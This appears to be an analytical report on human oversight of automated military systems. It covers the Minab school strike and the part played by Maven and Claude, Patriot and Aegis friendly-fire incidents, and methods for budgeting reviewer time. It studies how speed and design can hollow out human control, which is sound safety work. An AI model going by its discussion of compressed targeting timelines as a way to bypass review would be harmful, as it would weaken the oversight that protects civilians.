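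The next step in CAST is to explain why proceeding made sense to them. China's state news agency Xinhua relayed more of the CNN report in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). According to this account, Pentagon leaders pressed subordinates for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts had time to update only the most urgent entries, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the school's, stayed unchanged.

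Updating launchers first was sensible, but it does not explain why unverified buildings had to be on the list for the first day. Buildings do not move, so a week's delay would usually matter less for a building than for a launcher, although the people and equipment inside might leave once the bombing began.

The Decoder cites earlier reports that the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House later counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

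If an analyst needs four hours to verify one fixed site properly, checking 1,000 targets would take 4,000 hours, or 20 days for 25 analysts working eight hours a day. Although the four hours are a guess, the result suggests that a large organisation could have done the work if it had started a month early, but not if it had started the night before. The tempo of the first day therefore reflected earlier choices about when to start checking and how many people to assign.

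### What Maven and Claude did

Maven gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield and is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. Albergotti describes users planning a strike by clicking and dragging, with help on choices such as munitions and fuel. Within Maven, Claude, a large language model, scans and summarises documents. The Post reports that in the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The AI tools also assessed strikes afterwards.

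Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude picked out the school. The reports fit two possibilities. Maven may have only carried forward an entry from a list that analysts had compiled over many years, or it may have raised the site's priority or brought it to a planner's attention when it might otherwise have been overlooked. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a list, which favours the first possibility. The software's logs should show which occurred.

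Even in the first sequence, Maven affected the conditions for oversight. Adopting a tool that compresses days of planning into minutes is a design decision about the whole targeting process. More targets reach reviewers, and each gets less attention unless somebody also adds reviewers or verifies records in advance. The software could also make an old entry look current. A reviewer who sees coordinates and a priority ranking cannot tell that the site was last examined carefully years ago unless the designers chose to display that date.

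### The record and the note that never reached it

The central **data decision** was to leave the site classified as military after it had changed. The Decoder reports that the building was reviewed several times without anyone updating the database, and according to Kaine's letter, the school "continued to be revalidated". Revalidation can catch a change only if the reviewer compares the entry with newer information.

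Outdated imagery may not fully explain the strike. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area had been there for at least a year or two by then. If that date is right, the images showed a school, and a reviewer either did not look closely or accepted the existing label. However, CNN's sources describe some of the intelligence as ten years old, so the reports disagree about what the reviewers had.

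At least one analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Leaving the two systems unconnected was a design decision, though whoever made it may not have thought of it as one. As a result, everyone who consulted the official entry continued to believe that the building had not changed, even though the organisation had a record of the change.

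The missing software link and the bypassed warnings were separate failures that call for different remedies. The 2019 note concerned this specific site, but it got lost. Senior commanders did receive the later warnings, but these were general, only that the intelligence needed checking. Better software connections would have delivered the note, but they would not have made a commander in a hurry act on the warnings.

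The database had been a known problem for years. The DIA's system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When asked about the flaws, a DIA spokesperson did not directly address them, but referred to the thorough work of the assigned analysts.

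Kaine's first two questions to Hegseth are ones that an investigator using CAST might ask. He asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target after a report. If either kind of procedure is missing, the analyst in 2019 had no reliable way to get a problem corrected after noticing it.

### The people who were no longer there

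Two staffing decisions may have contributed, the first of which concerns the specialists who check targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led Project Maven, the AI programme the software is named after. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The Post's source also thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command.

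The second decision was to dismantle the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm. ProPublica reports that the programme ran from 2022 to 2025, and that officials believe it would have reduced the harm in Iran. In *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*, Rose (2026) reports that members of Congress have warned that the administration may be breaking the law by cutting this work.

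The cuts came soon before the strike, and it is plausible but unproven that they caused it. The error entered the record years before 2025, and the programme's staff evidently did not correct it while they were in place. They would have made a difference only if somebody had asked them to review the Minab site, they had consulted sources outside the target database, and commanders had waited for their answer. The internal report may show whether any of these was likely.

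### Were people, not AI, to blame?

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti's sources responded to speculation about AI by blaming the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists. The Arms Control Association notes that US officials also told the *New York Times* that the cause was human error, not new technology.

Several facts support this view. The misclassification predates the use of Claude, and people could have made the same mistake with paper maps. The armed forces mainly use AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance. AI might even have helped. An internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings, and software could run that search on every target, checking the 700th as thoroughly as the first.

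If this account is right, the strike did not happen because a model hallucinated a target and a careless officer approved it, and removing AI from the process would not have corrected the record. No evidence has appeared that AI misidentified the building, so the strike does not show that AI makes this kind of error.

Attributing the strike to human error is consistent with an upstream explanation, because Albergotti's sources blame analysts who worked on the lists long before the war and whoever failed to pass on what those analysts found. "Human error" means that a person rather than a machine made the first mistake, but it doesn't explain why a mistake from years earlier survived repeated reviews and a commander's approval.

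The account also leaves open whether speed contributed to the strike. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), published in September, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. These officials cited outdated intelligence and the wrong classification, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Both groups of officials could be right, because people may have created the error and an accelerated process may then have reduced the chance of finding it. The September account is closer to the inquiry, but its sources are also anonymous, and "heavy reliance" could mean anything from trusting a ranking to using Maven as a convenient map.

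The bypassed warnings are harder to explain by earlier lifecycle decisions. If senior commanders knew that the records were stale and had the authority to wait, they had at least part of what an overseer needs and still let the error through. That would count against the claim that failures of this kind begin early, but how strongly depends on how free the commanders were to refuse. Pressure from the Pentagon's leaders might have made delay difficult or impossible, and the available reports don't show which.

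### Hindsight and the missing stopping point

Anyone who knows that the building was a school will immediately spot the playground in a satellite image, but the analysts had thousands of entries and no way of knowing which would matter. In her guidance for CAST, Leveson warns investigators about this hindsight bias and asks them to explain why an action seemed reasonable to the person who took it, instead of listing what that person should have done. Investigators can guard against the bias by judging each alternative as a policy for all the records. Only with hindsight could someone have known to check the school in Minab in particular, but somebody could have adopted a rule in 2019 to check every building whose entry was more than three years old before striking it, and could have estimated the resources this would take.

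Backward tracing also has no natural end. The stale entry can be traced to the manual database, the database to its late replacement, the delay to budgets, and the budgets to twenty years of counterterrorism. Each step may be true, but each is further from anything that would have changed what the approving officer saw. An inquiry can just as easily stop too early. If it ends with the last analyst to revalidate the site, it will recommend retraining analysts, and the next analyst will work with the same unconnected tools. Investigators can choose a stopping point that suits their superiors and still present a logical chain.

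### A test for each link

One question helps with both problems: **would a different decision, reasonable at the time, have given the overseer a real chance to catch the error?**

To apply this test, an investigator names a specific alternative and the person or office that could have chosen it. The alternative has to be reasonable given what they knew, including the burden it would have imposed across all targets. The investigator then works out what the overseer would have known at the moment of approval, how long they would have had and whether they could have withheld the strike. The test uses "a real chance", a weaker standard than "would have prevented", because nobody can prove what a commander would have done with better information. Investigators can often show, however, that the information would have arrived.

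The question also gives a reason to stop when no one at the next level up had an alternative with a traceable effect on the overseer. Going higher would add history, but not a cause that a programme can act on.

| Earlier decision | Kind | Alternative at the time | A real chance for the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the analyst's tool unconnected to the target database | Design | Attach every note about a listed site to its entry | Yes, if someone had to resolve the note before revalidation |
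| Revalidate the site under its old classification | Data | Compare new and old images at each review | Yes, because the changes were visible by 2017 |
| Keep target vetting optional | Design | Require it for entries past a set age | Probably, if the vetters used fresh sources |
| Proceed despite the warnings | Operational | Hold back fixed sites until someone had checked them | Yes, if superiors would have tolerated a delay |
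| Speed up planning with Maven and Claude | Design | Limit the daily list to what reviewers could check | Unclear without a record of review times |
| Let the targeting workforce shrink | Staffing | Train and keep more specialists | Possibly, but hard to trace to one entry |
| End the civilian-harm programme | Staffing | Keep it running | Unclear, since nobody has shown it would have reviewed this site |

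The first two rows pass most clearly. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been taken off the list, so if the entry had been corrected, nobody would have needed to be vigilant on the day. The alternatives were also reasonable. An official auditor had criticised the database by 2020, and attaching notes to entries is routine in far less consequential record systems.

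The decision in the fourth row also passes the test, although it was made close to the strike. A programme should therefore not take "upstream" to mean "long ago". The senior commanders who waived the check were overseers themselves, but their decision also determined what everyone after them could know. A lawyer or missile crew later in the process could not restore the check.

The verdict for the staffing rows is "unclear". The cuts may well have increased the risk across thousands of targets, which is a serious finding in itself, but they cannot be shown to have caused this strike.

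### What changed afterwards

By 11 March the United States was sending in more analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground shifted, according to the Post. This addresses the shortage of time if the analysts compare each site with current sources and do not simply confirm the entry.

The administration was also replacing Claude, Maven's language model, with rival tools across its networks. The reason was a dispute with Anthropic, which forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and was unrelated to Minab. Changing the model will not correct the outdated entry, and a different model will summarise it just as fluently.

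The *Los Angeles Times* investigation preceded a Pentagon initiative on AI agents. The Decoder presents the initiative as a move towards what some targeting experts want: connected databases and an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. Such a comparison might well have flagged the school. Because it uses a source separate from the target database, it would avoid a common-cause failure, in which one wrong record defeats every check that relies on it. It would still need a rule to hold strikes on flagged targets, since the commanders in CNN's account went ahead despite warnings.

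The usual process for learning from a strike stopped partway. A battle damage assessment normally has three stages, and in the third, analysts examine all the relevant intelligence in depth. Cohen's sources say the first two were complete within a week but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. A US official replied that the formal inquiry was meant to replace it, and that the findings submitted in April needed further examination because the failures "went back years". Either way, officers still choosing targets in Iran could not read what the people involved in the Minab strike had told investigators.

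## How design and training shaped oversight of Patriot and Aegis

Most of what the public knows about Minab comes from anonymous officials. Two older air defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, are better documented in official inquiries, test reports and testimony from people who worked on them. Their history shows what happens when people have to check a fast machine during a war. Both systems predate machine learning in weapons and classify what the radar detects by rules that engineers wrote, so they cannot show how people cope with errors that nobody can trace to a rule.

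### Three incidents in 2003

The Army first fielded Patriot in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Patriot's operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

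During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically), got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The American investigation reached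 the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy battery and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept it from firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017). About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The officer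 directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

The improvised safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the shot after launch, a recommendation Hawley considers hindsight bias.

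### Where the causes began

The Tornado matched the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile because the description covered missiles from all over the world. The RAF board thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

A missing IFF reply was also one of the criteria for classifying an object as hostile. The computer had misclassified the Tornado partly because the aircraft's transponder did not reply, and the crew's own query relied on the same transponder, making this a common-cause failure. The transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit did not warn the airmen of every such fault. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. The board suspected that poor communications had made the codes harder to obtain. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from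 the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

The board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting systems to soldiers, puts it at less than ten seconds. The board's figure is probably better, since it had the witness statements. The board also found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their best option was to wait, although that would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile. The Army had trained them instead to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

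A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly jets fly at that altitude, and hesitation could have led to the destruction of a city. Patriot works much lower, where radar tracks are far more ambiguous. The first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode, but the Army became more confident in it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

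Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors and never tested whether they could. Officials tended to dismiss human performance problems in tests as training issues to be fixed later, and most were never fixed. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that poor IFF performance, seen in many exercises, had never been robustly fixed.

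| Cause | Stage | What the crew lacked as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic firing logic borrowed from Safeguard | Plan | Points at which to question a single engagement |
| Missile criteria written for threats worldwide | Design | A label that could tell an Iraqi missile from a landing jet |
| Transponder faults hidden from the cockpit | Design | A warning from the airmen that they could not reply |
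| Test errors neither fully fixed nor taught | Develop | A reason to doubt the label |
| IFF problems left unresolved after exercises | Develop and deploy | A reliable way to confirm a friend |
| Short training built on rote drills | Deploy | Practice in recognising false alarms |
| Battery in action without its communications equipment | Deploy | The wider air picture |

Several decisions in the table pass the test applied to the Minab decisions, because a reasonable alternative would have given the crew a real chance. Narrower criteria might have kept the missile symbol off the screen. More training alone would have helped less. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk substantially, given how little time and information they had to overrule the computer.

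Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and he says an investigator later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. This account favours Hawley, and later studies rely heavily on him. But the RAF board published its findings on training and trust in May 2004, and the Defense Science Board finished its work in June. Hawley's team first briefed its assessment that October, so these conclusions did not originate with him.

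The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Even so, during a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley gives an administrative reason why such findings did not lead to changes. The Army's independent evaluator could require a repair plan from the managers responsible for equipment, but not from the commands responsible for training. By 2017 training was still not substantially longer, and crews moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

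### How rare threats make false alarms common

The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot defended, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 to 1.

Suppose the system detects all nine missiles and mistakes only 0.1% of friendly flights for threats. It would then raise 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so 18% of its alarms would be correct.

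In general, if *M* missiles are all detected, *F* friendly aircraft fly and the system misclassifies a fraction *f* of them, the share of alarms that are real is *M* / (*M* + *fF*). The result is very sensitive to *f*:

| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | about 4 | 69% |
| 0.001% | fewer than 1 | 96% |

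An alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the system misclassifies fewer than about one flight in 4,600.

These rates are assumptions, since the public inquiries do not give a measured one. A single flight could also pass several of the 60 or so Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board estimated that radars had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 0.005%, but Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US units, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft. (Some accounts say three in 12, which includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.) False alarms were more common than shootdowns. A television reporter embedded with a battery, quoted in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), described friendly aircraft and things that "didn't exist at all" appearing as incoming ballistic missiles.

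The odds may have been even worse for the Tornado crew. All nine real missiles were ballistic, and the Defense Science Board mentions no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile. If Iraq launched none, every anti-radiation missile alarm was false, even if the system rarely made that mistake.

The ratio also explains why the automatic mode could seem sensible to its designers. With 1,000 incoming missiles and the same 41 false alarms, 96% of alarms would be real, and an operator who paused over each one might let some missiles through. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. The error was to use the automatic mode, with crews trained to trust it, in a war with very few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Crews cannot work out the ratio from the screen, but campaign planners can estimate it, then choose the mode and brief the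 crews accordingly.

### Similar modes on Navy ships

Aegis is the combat system on many US cruisers and destroyers. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare it with Patriot because the two offer comparable levels of automation:

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
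| Identify by hand | Operator judges each track | Operator judges each track |
| Identify automatically | One mode assigns identities | Crew can activate separate rules for querying, identifying and dropping tracks |
| Propose a shot | Semi-automatic mode; operator engages | "Auto SM"; operator engages |
| Fire unless stopped | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

The Army and Navy use these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and the two people in a battery's control van conducted the engagement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly, and tells crews to have as many air units as possible investigate a contact that does not reply. The CSET study concludes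 that the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions and the Army to favour the system's.

The manual is weaker evidence for this contrast than it first appears because, under the same passage, crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. The Patriot crew was in that position with the Tornado, so the Navy's rule might have led to the same shot. However, a Navy crew would probably have had more colleagues and sensors to consult first.

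### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. More human involvement did not protect the airliner, because the crew made the mistake. Kahn and colleagues point out that the crew were already fighting Iranian boats, that intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before.

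Early investigations blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread whatever contradicts it. Ding puts more weight on the equipment. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To tell, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, had argued heatedly for an indicator of altitude change. He recalls that the Navy and RCA discussed the written software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

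Another possible cause is confusion over track numbers. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, a crew member who asked about the old number received an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Aegis did not alert the crew that the number had changed. This reconstruction is uncertain, and the crew may instead have misread the falling distance to the aircraft as a falling altitude.

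Either explanation makes the Vincennes case more like the Patriot cases than the usual summary suggests. The correct information was in the system, but the crew could not easily use it in the roughly four minutes they had. Ding notes that the official investigation mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Stress and expectation may still have been decisive, and nobody can show that an altitude indicator would have saved the flight.

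A more recent case also counts against a simple contrast between the services. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, whose crew ejected and survived. A second jet narrowly escaped. The Navy's investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Janes reports that the Navy blamed too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough.

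Having more people check a decision helps only if one of them is ready to stop it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track previously identified as an enemy cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but no orders followed.

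### What the comparison supports

The record does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. Patriot defended fixed areas on land beneath thousands of friendly flights, while an Aegis ship protects itself and the ships around it and has a much larger crew. Patriot's two shootdowns happened within two weeks, and the two Aegis shootdowns were 36 years apart. Nobody can turn these numbers into comparable rates without knowing how long each system spent near friendly or civilian aircraft. No experiment has assigned similar crews to the two doctrines, and the Navy manual was written after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned.

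There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that people had quite different jobs in Patriot and Aegis, despite the systems' similar modes, because the services chose different defaults, crews and training. Buying a system with a manual option therefore does not determine how much control people will have over it in use.

Counting only friendly-fire incidents also leaves out the harm that automation prevented. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles in 2003, stopping eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy officer, argues that insisting on human judgment assumes there is time for it. It opens with a fictional destroyer whose captain has set Aegis to require permission to fire. Supersonic missiles then arrive within five seconds of the alarm. In that situation, requiring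 human approval would offer no protection and could lose the ship, though the story doesn't show how often such a situation would arise.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of operating air defence systems have set a low working standard for human control. Armed forces came to treat operators as in control even when they had little time and a limited understanding of the system, and this practice may shape what armed forces accept from newer weapons. Hawley's experience supports this argument. US policy required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot without clearly defining it, and he writes that decision makers thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station was enough to meet the requirement.

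The US military's response to the 2003 incidents complicates their argument, because it did not simply accept its existing standard. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, and after the F/A-18 incident the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. But this mainly moved the decision to someone else, and Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask for permission.

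## Deciding the human's role before development starts

After the shootdowns of 2003, the US military had to decide in the middle of a war who could order a Patriot battery to fire. A team starting a new programme can make that kind of decision before anyone writes software, while the plan is easy to change and can still be dropped. The team states what the system is for and where its use ends, lists the decisions involved, assigns each one to a person or a machine, and estimates the time and staff that oversight will need. It then decides whether to proceed, narrow the use or stop.

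Official enthusiasm can make stopping difficult. The UK Government's *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024), a defence concept note, calls the growing use of human-machine teams "inevitable, necessary, and desirable" and notes that data now arrive faster than people can process them. That may be a good reason to want AI, but it also casts doubt on whether people can check its output.

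### Stating the use and its limits

In Assaad and Hepworth's model, the team that sets the system's limits also begins three activities that it repeats at every later stage: reviewing the legal and policy requirements, considering the people involved, and assessing risks. During planning, this work is mostly forecasting. The team identifies which rules will apply, and can use technical standards where no rule exists yet. It works out who will need training, including maintainers, safety staff and developers as well as the commander. It drafts a first risk assessment, which it updates at later stages.

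Each activity needs a named person and a written record. At Minab, it was unclear even which organisation was responsible for keeping the school's entry current.

The AutoPractices toolkit is more specific about limits, which can cover places, periods, types of target, and how long a system may run before somebody has to review or retest it. The team should also name the uses for which AI is unsuitable. The toolkit directs these early practices mainly at political and strategic decision-makers, because how much risk to accept is partly a political choice. An engineer can estimate how often a system will mistake a home for a command post, but has no authority to decide what error rate is acceptable.

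A statement of use such as "support targeting" rules out nothing. A more useful one might be "propose fixed military sites in one region, from images less than 30 days old, at a rate that ten reviewers can check". Designers would then know that the system must display the date of each image, and a commander who wanted to use it against moving vehicles would know that nobody had planned for that use.

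For a longer list of things to consider, a team can turn to CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, written by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. After removing duplicates and anything that nobody could measure, test or act on, they had 565 questions. They sorted these into 13 "dimensions":

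- common terminology
- continuous legal accountability
- degree of autonomy
- necessity of autonomy
- command and control
- protected people and objects
- records from before operations
- records from during operations
- human-machine teaming
- adequate testing
- training and education
- mission length and area
- civil and natural rights

One of the questions is whether the system can alert its operator to a malfunction. If it can't, perhaps because an enemy could jam the link, the programme has to reduce the risk or accept it. Stumborg and colleagues point out that a programme manager without money for secure communications may pass the risk on to the fleet. Writing the answer down at least shows who accepted the risk and on whose behalf.

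A team shouldn't score itself by counting the questions it can answer with yes. The researchers chose not to rank the questions, because a question's importance depends on the mission, and how often it came up in the documents is a poor guide to that importance. For example, only two of the documents mentioned recognising an act of surrender.

### Assigning each decision

The next steps are to divide the work between people and machines, which engineers call function allocation. Assaad and Hepworth's hypothetical command-and-control system illustrates one possible result.

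| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which missions to plan for the uncrewed vehicles | Commander, using software to compare options |
| Whether something is a possible threat | AI tools, with confirmation from autonomous and human team-mates |
| Whether the threat is real and an attack lawful | Commander, with a legal review led by people |
| How urgent the threat is | Commander |
| What to do about it | Software proposes, commander authorises |
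| Whether to continue once the action has begun | Commander, while the vehicle and the area remain under observation |
| Whether the action worked | Autonomous reconnaissance team, sent by the software |

The list sets out authority carefully, but it gives most of the decisions to one commander. Assaad and Hepworth don't estimate how long those decisions take. Suppose the commander needs ten minutes to judge a threat and authorise a response, then 15 minutes to follow the action. At 25 minutes per threat, the commander can finish only two an hour. If the tools find six an hour, the commander has 150 minutes of work every hour. Under the example's rule that no decision means no action, the remaining threats go unanswered. This protects anyone the system has wrongly identified, but it also means that some real attackers aren't stopped, so the commander will be under pressure to check faster.

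The last row has a different weakness. If the target record wrongly describes a school as a naval base, the reconnaissance team may report a successful strike on a naval base. Somebody would have to compare at least some of these reports with a source outside the system.

If software does every task it can, people may lose the skills they need to check it. An analyst who no longer identifies buildings from images will gradually become worse at noticing when the software misidentifies one. AutoPractices therefore recommends asking at this stage whether routine use would make people's skills decay. One remedy is to keep some routine cases for people even though the software could handle them, which raises staffing costs.

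Each row should also cover two of CNA's dimensions. "Degree of autonomy" concerns whether commanders can adjust how much the machine does by itself when conditions change, so the plan should name who may do that. "Continuity of legal accountability" concerns whether, at every moment and for every component, somebody understands how it works and is legally accountable for authorising its use. Listing only "commander" is not enough if the commander doesn't know about the component that sorts the sensor data.

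### Estimating time and staff

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on the work of HFM-330, a NATO research group that spent four years on how to build human control into military AI. Boardman and McNeish are researchers at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and do not speak for the Ministry of Defence.

The group used six dimensions of human control, each of which a system can satisfy to varying degrees. People need freedom to choose among the possible actions, a way to change what the system does, and time to do it. They also need to understand the situation and the system, and to predict how the system will behave. Most of these dimensions overlap with the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. Prediction should be listed separately because a person who sets limits in advance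 has to foresee what the system will do within them. None of the six covers tiredness or boredom, so a team using this list should add self-control.

The group also drafted example requirements. One requires a system to give trained people "[sufficient time]" to understand, decide and act, where the brackets mark a value that each project must supply. Before development starts, the team needs to know whether people could realistically have enough time.

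*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper that is not specifically about defence, helps to explain what can go wrong. It argues that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. This capacity includes how quickly someone can react and how often they can intervene, which need to be calculated separately.

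**Speed** concerns a single case. The time to check a recommendation plus the time for a stop command to take effect must be shorter than the time before harm occurs. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, hiring more people won't make it fast enough.

**Volume** is the number of recommendations that arrive in a day. If *N* arrive, each check takes *t* minutes and each reviewer has *h* productive hours a day, the work requires *N* × *t* / (60 × *h*) reviewers.

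If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, the checks take about 333 hours, which requires 42 people working eight productive hours each. A unit with only ten people working those hours has 4.8 minutes per recommendation. At the 20 seconds per approval that +972 Magazine reported for Lavender, one person could get through all 1,000 in under six hours.

| Time per recommendation | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed |
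|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 500 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 |
| 4.8 minutes | 80 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |

The four-hour row uses the earlier guess of how long it takes to verify a fixed site such as the one at Minab. In every row, a person approves each recommendation, so the plan also has to state the time per case.

Forty-two reviewers is also a minimum. Few people can concentrate on images for eight hours, and if each reviewer manages six productive hours, the number rises to 56. If the unit works every day and each reviewer works five days out of seven, it has to employ 59 people to have 42 on duty, before allowing for leave and illness.

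Recommendations may also arrive in bursts. If half of them (500) come in the first two hours of an eight-hour shift, 42 reviewers will have checked only 252 by then, and the next case to arrive will wait about two hours. That delay is usually acceptable when the target is a bridge, but usually not when it is a truck, which may have moved in the meantime.

The result depends heavily on *t*, so the team should measure it before any software exists. It can time experienced analysts as they work through past cases, including difficult ones, with the sources the future overseers will have. Timing only easy cases will make the staffing look more adequate than it is.

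### Checking only the high-risk cases

A programme that cannot staff 42 reviewers may reserve the full check for high-risk recommendations. Stuart Nelson argues for something similar in *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post for the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). He considers human approval a necessary safeguard that works well for slow, low-risk tasks but may not scale to faster and more independent systems. He wants future systems to pass a decision to a person only when the decision really matters. AutoPractices also recommends more human intervention where the risk is higher.

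If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations get the full 20 minutes each and the other 800 get one minute each, the total is exactly 80 hours, which the ten people can now cover.

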